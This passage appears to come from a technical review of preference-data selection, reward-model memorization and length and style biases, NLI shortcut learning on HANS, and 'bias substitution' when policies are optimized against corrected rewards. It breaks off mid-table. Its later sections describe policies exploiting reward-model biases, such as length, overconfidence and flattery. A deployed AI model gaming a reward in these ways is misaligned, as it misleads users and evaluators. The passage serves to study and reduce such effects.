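Most tests of this idea on preference data train a policy directly, without a reward model. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored several responses to each prompt and called the variance of those scores "variability". High variability therefore means an easy choice, unlike in cartography. They grouped the third of prompts with the highest variability and divided the rest by average quality. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B won on AlpacaEval after training on UltraFeedback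 with DPO or SimPO, a related method.

| Training data | DPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| Random third | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| Easy choices | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Hard choices, low-quality responses | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| Hard choices, high-quality responses | 17.7 | 25.2 |

Easy choices did worst. Hard choices between low-quality responses did about as well as random data, so the advantage of hard choices between high-quality responses seems to come mainly from the quality of the responses.

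In other experiments, easy data gave better results. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also divides UltraFeedback into three parts by the difference between the two responses' ratings, and trains with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Pairs with large differences gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), dropping the hardest 70% of prompts raised a policy's length-corrected win rate from 36.4% to 39.5%, while a random selection lowered it to 35.1%.

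These experiments have different results partly because they use different definitions of difficulty. None of them measures whether the model relies less on a shortcut, but they show that easy preference data can be useful.

### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues made maps of this sort for reward models in July 2026. They trained 25 models on overlapping subsets of each of two datasets. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other 5. Its memorization score is the difference between two averages:

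$$\text{memorization} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_c \succ y_r) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

If the models give the chosen response a probability of 0.95 when trained on the pair and 0.60 when not, the pair's score is 0.35. A pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93 scores only 0.02, because the models can predict the chosen response almost as well from the other training data.

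Memorization was concentrated on pairs that were easy for people. The more strongly users preferred one response, the more confident the models were about pairs they had trained on. On held-out pairs, preference strength made little difference except at the extremes. The models had therefore memorized many clear choices without learning to recognize new ones. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since an ideal reward model would generalize to obvious pairs and memorize the difficult ones. The training loss for PRISM included preference strength, which may have contributed to the pattern, but the same pattern appeared in the Community dataset, where the loss did not include it.

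The reward models also memorized exceptions to their shortcuts. In PRISM, they favored responses from the language models that people liked most on average, and had to memorize the pairs in which a less popular model won. They also favored longer responses, and had to memorize the pairs in which a shorter one won. Many of the most heavily memorized pairs had very short chosen responses, some only one word long.

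A pair can therefore be easy for people, or easy for reward models, which get it right without having seen it. Removing the pairs that are easy for people would discard many of the clearest labels. Removing those that are easy for models is closer to what debiasing requires, because it would discard many pairs in which the longer, more compliant response won. However, the pairs in the middle of the PRISM map, with moderate probabilities both in training and when held out, often concern political controversies. Users with different views may want different answers to these, so keeping only uncertain pairs could fill a dataset with disagreements.

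Verhoeven and colleagues didn't test removing easy examples. They also trained for three epochs even though validation accuracy peaked after one, so their models probably memorized more than a typical reward model does.

### Postponing pairs with a large prompt-free margin

Mao and colleagues postpone training on some pairs instead of removing them. They select pairs by the prompt-free margin, the part of the reward margin that doesn't depend on the prompt. A large positive value means the model would score the chosen response higher after almost any prompt. If the value is negative, the model generally scores the rejected response higher when the prompt is left out of account.

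During training, they sample pairs, compute each one's prompt-free margin under the current reward model and train on those below a threshold. The others go back into the pool for later, though each pair can go back only a limited number of times. To set the threshold, they divide the latest margins into two clusters and move the old threshold $\lambda_t$ part of the way towards the boundary $\hat\lambda_t$ between them:

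$$\lambda_{t+1} = \alpha\lambda_t + (1-\alpha)\hat\lambda_t$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, a threshold of 1 and a boundary of 2, the new threshold is 1.1.

If a reward model has started to favor long responses, pairs in which the shorter response won tend to have low prompt-free margins, so the model trains on them first. The method therefore resembles reweighting, except that the reward model serves as its own bias-only model and the selection changes as training proceeds.

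On an artificially length-biased dataset, the method raised a small model's RewardBench average from 50.6% to 55.8%. The table shows results for larger models trained on ordinary preference data. The last row gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 when a reward model picks the best of 32 responses.

| Test | Ordinary training (%) | *RRM* pairs (%) | Postponing pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
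| RewardBench, Llama-3-8B | 72 | 77 | 82 |
| RewardBench, Mistral-7B | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| AlpacaEval 2, best of 32 | 35.8 | 41.1 | 44.7 |

These are large gains, each averaged over three runs. But the comparison doesn't include a version that postpones pairs with a large total margin, so it doesn't show whether the gains come from separating out the prompt-free part. Mislabeled pairs often have negative prompt-free margins too, so label noise can undermine this method just as it undermines upweighting a first model's errors.

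### Choosing weights by their effect on a benchmark

A method from September 2026 estimates what each training pair does to a chosen bias. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, began with a Gemma 2 9B reward model trained on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork dataset. They sampled many slightly altered versions of its parameters that still fit the training data well. Across these versions, they computed the susceptibility of a benchmark loss $\phi$ to each pair $j$:

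$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_j - L\big]$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ is the average training loss. If the versions that fit a pair unusually well also do well on the benchmark, the susceptibility is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

Wang and colleagues then solved for the smallest change in the training pairs' weights that should raise the loss on RM-Bench's easy pairs and lower it on the normal and hard pairs. In the easy pairs, the correct response has the more elaborate style. The resulting weight was negative for 5.3% of the training pairs, so they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs. They trained a new reward model with these weights, and another with separate targets for chat, code, math and two kinds of safety prompts.

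| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | RM-Bench average (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| One target for all subjects | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Separate targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With a single target, the gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 45 to 17 points without reversing. But the weights were fitted to RM-Bench, so the gains there aren't independent evidence. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell with both sets of weights, even though Wang and colleagues had consulted it when choosing their settings.

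The single target also lowered accuracy on RM-Bench prompts that test whether a reward model wrongly prefers refusals to helpful answers, from 92.2% to 75.4% on normal pairs and from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy ones. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The average weight of these pairs had dropped to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 reversed about two thirds of the lost accuracy and kept the gain on hard pairs. A model can get these pairs right by choosing the longer response, but it also learns from them not to refuse reasonable requests.

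The weights did more than penalize length. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the pairs by length alone, accuracy on hard pairs rose above accuracy on easy ones, and the RewardBench 2 score fell further than with the original weights. The weights computed for the 9B model also raised accuracy on hard pairs for other Gemma 2 models, by 16.0 points at 2B and 13.6 points at 27B, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

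### Is removal supported for reward models?

The evidence doesn't yet support removing easy pairs from reward-model training, though the idea is plausible. In NLI, training on the most ambiguous third of the data gave better out-of-distribution results than training on the whole dataset. On WinoGrande, however, training on a small set of ambiguous examples failed until some easy ones were included. Postponing pairs has given promising results in reward models, but those pairs remain available for later training. The experiments that discard data mostly train policies rather than reward models, and their results conflict.

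*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It selects 10% of the pairs in four datasets by difficulty, measured by the reward margin implied by a DPO-trained model. It then uses RewardBench to test the reward models trained on the selected pairs. But overall accuracy on RewardBench can't show whether a model relies less on length or formatting.

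A better test would train a separate reward model on each of four datasets: all the pairs, a random third, the most variable third, and the most variable third with a tenth of it replaced by easy pairs. It would report accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is, and have people check a sample of the labels in each third.

Developers could also try a narrower filter that removes only the easy pairs a length-only model solves. But that filter would remove the short refusals in Skywork, so developers would have to check what else a reward model learns from those pairs before discarding them.

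## Do stronger pretrained models make debiasing unnecessary?

Better pretrained models raised scores on NLI challenge sets more than debiasing did. Most comparisons of debiasing methods used BERT-base, but RoBERTa-large with ordinary training scores higher on HANS than debiased versions of BERT-base. If the same holds for reward models, developers could switch to a stronger base model instead of debiasing the one they have.

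### Ten models without debiasing

Liu, Zheng and colleagues first trained ten models on MNLI in the standard way, then tested debiasing methods, which often helped with one bias and hurt with another. The table shows percentage scores for five of the ten models and, in the last row, for BERT-base trained with product of experts to counter word-overlap bias.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Misleading hypotheses, MNLI | Average transfer |
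|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (not pretrained) | 77.3 | 49.8 | 66.3 | 32.5 |
| BERT-base | 83.5 | 63.8 | 73.9 | 58.0 |
| BERT-large | 85.7 | 70.4 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 72.0 | 80.9 | 62.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.9 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 66.1 |
| BERT-base, debiased | 82.8 | 71.0 | 70.1 | 56.6 |

Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-large raised HANS accuracy by 16.2 points, while the correction raised it by 7.2. The larger model also raised the other three scores, which the correction lowered. But RoBERTa-large was still only slightly better than chance on the half of HANS where the correct answer is non-entailment, as Joshi and colleagues found.

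### Learning from a few counterexamples

Pretraining on a lot of text might help a model handle sentence patterns that never occur in MNLI, or it might help the model learn more from the few MNLI examples that contradict the shortcut. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found evidence for the second explanation in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*.

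They counted 727 non-entailments in MNLI whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, out of 393,000 training examples. To test whether such examples matter, they removed non-entailments from the training data, starting with those with the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did little harm. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 examples, far more than 727, the models probably also learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

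Counterexamples take longer to learn than other examples. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off would miss much of this gain.

Some counterexamples are also too difficult for models to learn from only a few. QQP contains 247 pairs of questions that use the same words but are not duplicates. Yet every pretrained model scored between 36% and 43% on PAWS, which tests such pairs, about the same as BERT-base without pretraining (41%). When Tu and colleagues trained the models directly on HANS examples, all of them soon reached 100%, but they had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS even with nearly 12,000 PAWS examples. PAWS sentences are longer and differ in subtler ways. For example, one pair consists of a question containing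 "classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich" and the same question with the two adjectives swapped.

### The same model, trained 100 times

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS examples with high word overlap and no entailment, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On the simplest of these, which exchange the subject and the object ("the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor"), it ranged from 0% to 66%.

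In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base's overall HANS accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs, so a gain of a few points can be luck. If two methods both vary this much, the difference between their average accuracies has a standard error of about 2.2 points with five runs each. With one run each, the standard error is 4.8 points, which is as large as many published gains.

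Pretrained models still rely on dataset biases. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that debiasing with product of experts raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%, averaged over three runs. On the non-entailment examples with high word overlap, the debiased model averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points.

### Large language models on HANS

The most recent HANS results, from September 2026, are for two models released in 2024. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both models on a small part of MNLI. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) prompted GPT-4o to do the task without examples and trained BERT-base ten times for comparison.

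| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | HANS non-entailments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 84 | 52 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 92.0 | 69.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 92.8 | 72.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 91 | 82 | – |

Llama and Qwen did better than RoBERTa-large on MNLI but worse on HANS, where they labeled more than half of the non-entailments as entailments. The small training set may explain this, because 10,000 random examples from MNLI would contain only about 19 of its 727 counterexamples. Debiasing still helped when Gao and colleagues added written descriptions of the intended rule and of a misleading rule that the model learned to reject to the training examples. Accuracy on the non-entailments rose to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen, with little change on MNLI.

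GPT-4o did best on HANS, perhaps because it was not trained on MNLI for this test and so had less exposure to MNLI's artifacts. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) supports this explanation, since it found that fine-tuning large language models on NLI raised in-distribution accuracy but sharply lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. It also found recent language models much more robust than older models such as BERT.

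A higher HANS score can still be misleading. When Min and colleagues added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, so GPT-4o answered "non-entailment" more often.

Size alone doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), seven models with up to 32 billion parameters learned NLI from only 32 SNLI examples and scored 50–57% on HANS. Several had hardly learned the task, but even the best model reached 83% on SNLI and only 57% on HANS. *MERGE* (2025) found that both fine-tuned NLI models and large language models often fail when a single expression in an example changes. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's noun-removal experiments, reliance on MNLI's clues didn't depend on model size. The only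 exception to the pattern was the model that reasons before answering.

### Synthetic data and the overlap shortcut

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected that a model trained on text from another language model would rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to write NLI examples in the style of MNLI. They then trained Llama-2-7B classifiers on between 0 and 392,000 MNLI examples, followed by the synthetic examples.

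The results didn't consistently support the hypothesis. HANS accuracy fell while MNLI accuracy rose for the classifier that started with 20,000 MNLI examples, but this didn't happen in most other cases. Adding more MNLI data usually raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than adding synthetic data.

The composition of the two datasets may explain why the harm was limited. In MNLI, 90% of the pairs with complete word overlap are entailments. In the synthetic data, the figure is 92%, so the shortcut is only slightly more reliable. Counterexamples are about twice as common in the synthetic data as in MNLI, at 0.12% of all examples compared with 0.06%. (This count finds about 240 counterexamples in MNLI, fewer than the 727 of Tu and colleagues, probably because the two groups matched words differently.)

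Zhang and Pavlick also built a synthetic dataset in which every entailment had complete overlap and no other example did. Accuracy on HANS non-entailments with high overlap then fell towards zero. This fits the explanation that models need counterexamples. But the dataset also contained far more examples that supported the shortcut, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing counterexamples.

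### Reward models of different sizes

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model can recognize a correct answer regardless of its style. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and incorrect responses, then produced each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer, 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" changed to "entanglement," and 4.66 to a longer version of that wrong answer.

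The table shows some results from 2024. The last column is the gap between easy pairs, where the correct response has the more elaborate style, and hard pairs, where the incorrect one does.

| Reward model | Parameters | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Gap, easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | 7B | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 | 31.9 |
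| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| URM (Llama 3.1) | 8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 31.0 |
| Tulu 2.5, UltraFeedback | 70B | 78.3 | 64.8 | 45.4 | 32.9 |
| Tulu 2.5, preference mix | 70B | 72.8 | 65.6 | 50.7 | 22.1 |
| Nemotron | 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 |

Larger reward models tend to have a smaller gap, but size explains only part of the difference. Going from 7 to 20 billion parameters reduced InternLM2's gap by 8.4 points. But the gaps of two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B differ by 11.4 points, and those of two 70-billion-parameter Tulu versions differ by 10.8 points. On normal pairs, where style can't help, the 340-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the two based on Llama 3.1 8B.

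Researchers still find the gap in newly trained reward models. Before Wang and colleagues reweighted its data, their 2026 reward model had a larger gap than any model in the table.

### A benchmark that no fixed taste can solve

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) tests whether reward models adapt to the request in a prompt. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt for which that response is the best of the four. In one set, a short formal definition of armed robbery fits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long casual one fits a request for an explanation for teenagers.

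This design rules out any shortcut based on the response alone. A reward model that always scores response A above response B is right when the prompt calls for A and wrong when it calls for B, so its pairwise accuracy is exactly 50%. It also picks the best of four responses exactly 25% of the time.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the best pairwise accuracy among 24 reward models, at 69.97%. It is a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number for each response. The best accuracy at picking one response out of four was 49.27%.

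Three of the models allow a rough comparison between better training and a better base model. The original Skywork reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had a pairwise accuracy of 64.7%. The V2 reward model on the same base reached 68.0%, a gain of 3.3 points from newer preference data and other changes in training. Changing V2's base model to Qwen3 8B added another 2.0 points, bringing accuracy to 70.0%.

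### Scalar reward models and generative judges

A generative judge is a language model that evaluates responses by producing text. It can rank all the responses at once (listwise) or rate each one separately (pointwise). Developers can also use the probability it gives to a particular answer as a score, and the table calls a judge used this way a verifier. Consistency is the share of cases in which a model ranked the four responses in the same order for three paraphrases of a prompt.

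| Model | Type | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Best of four (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Listwise judge | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Listwise judge | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verifier | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Pointwise judge | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Pointwise judge | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

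A scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters was as accurate as a judge with 235 billion, and much more consistent. How a judge gives its answer also mattered more than its size. A 7-billion-parameter verifier did better than the 235-billion-parameter judge when the larger model rated responses one at a time.

Consistency alone doesn't make a reward model better, though. A model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent across paraphrases of it. Scalar models could be more consistent than judges partly because they rely less on the prompt, although their accuracy shows that they don't ignore it. The benchmark also tests only differences in style between responses written by language models, so a judge could still be better at finding factual errors.

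A DPO-trained model provides a third kind of reward, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability it assigns to a response and the probability assigned by the model it started from. Neither DPO models nor scalar reward models are clearly more robust. On RM-Bench, four DPO models did better than scalar reward models trained on the same preference data, with average accuracies of 57.5–62.1% compared with 52.2–60.1%. On RMGAP, the scalar version of Tulu 3 8B did better than the DPO version, with a pairwise accuracy of 62.7% compared with 55.4%.

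### Preferences inherited from the base model

Pretraining can also introduce bias. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Google's Gemma models tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love," while those built on Meta's Llama models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom" and "success." An earlier study found the same contrast between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data.

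The difference already exists in the base models. Any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ define an implicit reward, which says what one would have to reward in order to turn the first into the second:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

If Gemma gives an answer a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4, the implicit reward for turning Gemma into Llama is 1.39β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The ratio of the two probabilities can be huge for nonsense words that neither model would produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by their average. They compared versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 combinations, and the gap generally grew with model size, so a larger base model would not remove this difference.

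More preference data reduced the difference between reward models built on different base models. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model with the same data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. But reward models based on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs, and an existing pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000. That existing pair was trained with a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences.

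"Love" and "freedom" are both reasonable answers, so these preferences aren't errors in the way that answering "entailment" to a non-entailment is. The concern is that the reward model's preference between them depends on which base model the developers chose rather than on the human preferences they collected. The experiments used mostly one-word answers, so they don't show how much the inherited preferences affect the ranking of full responses.

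The base model may also determine how a reward model represents formatting. Sun and colleagues found that in six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, the features that respond to Markdown were concentrated in the first few layers and carried over from one model to another. They identified these features with tools trained on the base model. This suggests that the reward models inherited a way to detect Markdown, though not necessarily a preference for it.

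### Do preference data contain enough counterexamples?

Preference data contain many counterexamples to the rule that longer responses are better. If the shorter response wins in about 40% of pairs, as in the data of Zhao and colleagues, a dataset of 80,000 pairs contains about 32,000 counterexamples. MNLI is much larger but has only a few hundred counterexamples for word overlap. If the number of counterexamples were all that mattered, a pretrained reward model should easily learn not to rely on length.

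Stronger pretraining may not remove a reward model's length bias, because the labels themselves can favor longer responses. Judges who favor length still choose the shorter response when it is clearly better, so the dataset will contain many counterexamples to the rule that longer is better. But a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will favor length as much as the judges do. In MNLI, by contrast, a model that understood both sentences would have no reason to use word overlap as a separate rule.

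The reason for a judge's choice can also be hard to detect, as in PAWS. If a short proof beats a long one because the long one contains an error, a reward model that can't find the error can only memorize the pair, as the reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues did with pairs in which the shorter response won. On RM-Bench's hard math pairs, the 2024 Skywork reward model scored 28.4%, well below chance. Stronger base models should help because they can recognize more errors.

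Training time may matter too. BERT needed about ten passes through MNLI to learn as much as it could from the counterexamples, but the reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues reached their best validation accuracy after one. When preference labels are noisy, further passes may mainly make a reward model fit the labeling errors.

Counterexamples to less common biases may be scarce. A dataset can have thousands of pairs in which the shorter response won but very few in which a plain correct answer beat a wrong one with headings and bold text. Preference data may also contain few pairs that test a choice between values such as love and freedom, and training is then unlikely to change the preference the reward model started with. Whichever base model they use, developers can count such pairs before training and collect more where they are rare. A stronger base model can make better use of the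 pairs that exist, but it can't correct a preference for length that the judges put into the labels.

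## What changes when a policy is trained against the debiased model?

An NLI model's test set stays fixed, but best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning search for responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model still slightly overrates some feature, the search tends to find responses with a lot of that feature.

### How a small preference grows

With a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the total reward has a simple form:

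$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the lengths of the starting model's responses are normally distributed, and a debiased reward model still gives 0.1 extra points per standard deviation of length. If two responses are equally good but one standard deviation apart in length, the reward model prefers the longer one with probability 52.5%. This would hardly matter on a fixed test set. But if $\beta$ is 0.05, the average length under the optimal policy rises by 0.1/0.05 = 2 standard deviations, which makes the average response longer than about 98% of the original ones. Training usually stops before reaching the optimum, so the real effect would be smaller.

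### Removing one preference can release another

Features of responses also tend to occur together, so changing the reward for one can change how much of another the policy produces. Lamparth and colleagues derive this for normally distributed features. If $\Sigma$ contains the features' variances and correlations under the starting policy and $w$ contains the reward model's weights, the optimal policy shifts the average features by

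$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma w$$

Take two features, length and how confident a response sounds, each with a variance of 1. Their correlation is −0.5, so longer responses tend to sound less confident. The KL coefficient $\beta$ is 1, and the reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5. The shifts are

- length: 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 0.5 = 0.75
- confidence: (−0.5) × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0

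The policy's responses get longer but no more confident, because the reward for length offsets the reward for confidence. Now a developer sets the length weight to zero. The shifts become

- length: (−0.5) × 0.5 = −0.25
- confidence: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Confidence now rises by half a standard deviation, although its weight in the reward is still 0.5. Someone who checked only the weights would conclude that the correction had worked perfectly.

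The correction can also make responses worse than they would be without it. We can see this by adding a third feature to the reward, true quality, with a variance of 1 and a weight of 1. If quality has a correlation of 0.3 with length and 0 with confidence, average quality rises by 1.3 when the reward includes length but by only 1.0 when it doesn't. If the correlation with length is −0.3 instead, removing length increases the gain in quality from 0.7 to 1.0.

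The direction of the side effect depends on how length correlates with confidence. If longer responses sounded more confident, with a correlation of +0.5, removing the length weight would halve the rise in confidence, from 1.0 to 0.5.

Lamparth and colleagues give some evidence that a negative correlation is realistic. They cite research in which language models hedged and elaborated more when uncertain, and other research in which reward models gave higher scores to more confident answers. They also analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore also encourage flattery. But when the models gave a separate one-word verdict, siding with the person had no reliable association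 with length, so the connection depends on how one measures flattery.

### Rewards have a size as well as an order

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the rewards, but reinforcement learning also depends on their size. Under the optimal policy, a reward margin of 1 with $\beta$ = 0.5 multiplies the odds between two responses by e², or 7.4. Halving all rewards reduces this factor to e, or 2.7, just as doubling $\beta$ would. It leaves every ranking unchanged, so it doesn't affect ranking accuracy, the usual measure on reward-model benchmarks.

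Debiasing usually changes the spread of rewards. In the example with length and confidence, removing the length weight lowers the reward's standard deviation from 0.87 to 0.50. The policy would then move less partly because the rewards are weaker, not only because they are better. Many training procedures rescale rewards to a fixed spread. Restoring the original spread in this example multiplies the corrected reward by 1.73, which increases the rise in confidence from 0.50 to 0.87.

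The spread of rewards can also grow. If the reward gives length a weight of 0.5 and confidence a weight of 1, and the two have a correlation of −0.6, they partly cancel, and removing length raises the variance from 0.65 to 1. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the rewards on a fixed set of responses before and after any correction.

### Bias substitution and the other outcomes

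Lamparth and colleagues call a correction "bias substitution" when it reduces one bias but changes another spurious feature of the policy's responses without improving their true quality. They compare a policy optimized against the original reward with one optimized against the corrected reward, and classify the result by two changes.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
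|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because it removes a part of the feature that matters, such as the useful detail in longer responses. To tell which, a developer can train policies with fractions of the correction, such as a quarter or a half. If some fraction gives a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too strong, but if none does, weakening the correction won't help.

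The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. In one simulation, the reward curved upward as the targeted feature increased. The estimated slope was 1.0 on one dataset and −1.4 on another where the feature had lower values. The correction fitted to the first dataset therefore subtracted the feature, and the true reward fell. The correction fitted to the second added the feature, and the true reward rose.

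### Why fixed test data can't identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed test data can distinguish among successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every test response. The result covers ranking accuracy, results split by style, correlations between reward and length, and any combination of them.

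The proof uses one reward model, one correction, one test set and four starting policies. The reward is the sum of three features, but only the third is true quality, and the correction removes the first. The starting policies differ in how the first feature correlates with the other two. The table shows average values after training with $\beta$ = 1, first with the original reward and then with the corrected one. The third row uses a correlation of 0.25, but the proof holds for a range of values.

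| Correlation of feature 1 with feature 2 | Correlation of feature 1 with true quality | Feature 2 | True quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

With the corrected reward, all four policies have the same average for feature 2 and for true quality. The correction changes the outcome by different amounts for each policy because the original reward would have led to different results. The test data contain no information about these differences, since the correlations are properties of the starting policies.

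In the two middle rows, feature 2 falls towards its starting value of 0. The classification still counts this as a change in another spurious feature, although a bias that shrinks hasn't replaced anything in the ordinary sense. The theorem doesn't depend on feature 2 falling, because with a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0.5, feature 2 would rise from 0.5 to 1 and true quality would change as before. But anyone who labels a change "substitution" should also give its direction.

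The theorem proves that such cases exist but not how common they are. It also requires the test responses to come from a different distribution than the starting policy's. If they are samples from the starting policy, an evaluator who knows $\beta$ can weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would produce. This estimate is poor when the trained policy favors responses that the starting policy rarely gives. The theorem applies to most benchmarks because their responses come from a mix of other models.

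In a companion theorem, the sufficient evidence is the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature, measured on both trained policies' responses. The theorem nearly restates the definitions, since the outcome classes depend on exactly these quantities, but it is useful as a checklist and also applies to policies trained with DPO. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n selection or a short reinforcement learning run with at least two starting models, and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery.

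### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues looked for bias substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback. They subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

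$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They trained four policies for each of three values of $\lambda$ and tested them on questions from MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which requires a written answer. For TriviaQA, the policies also stated how likely their answers were to be correct. The table shows averages.

| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
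|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
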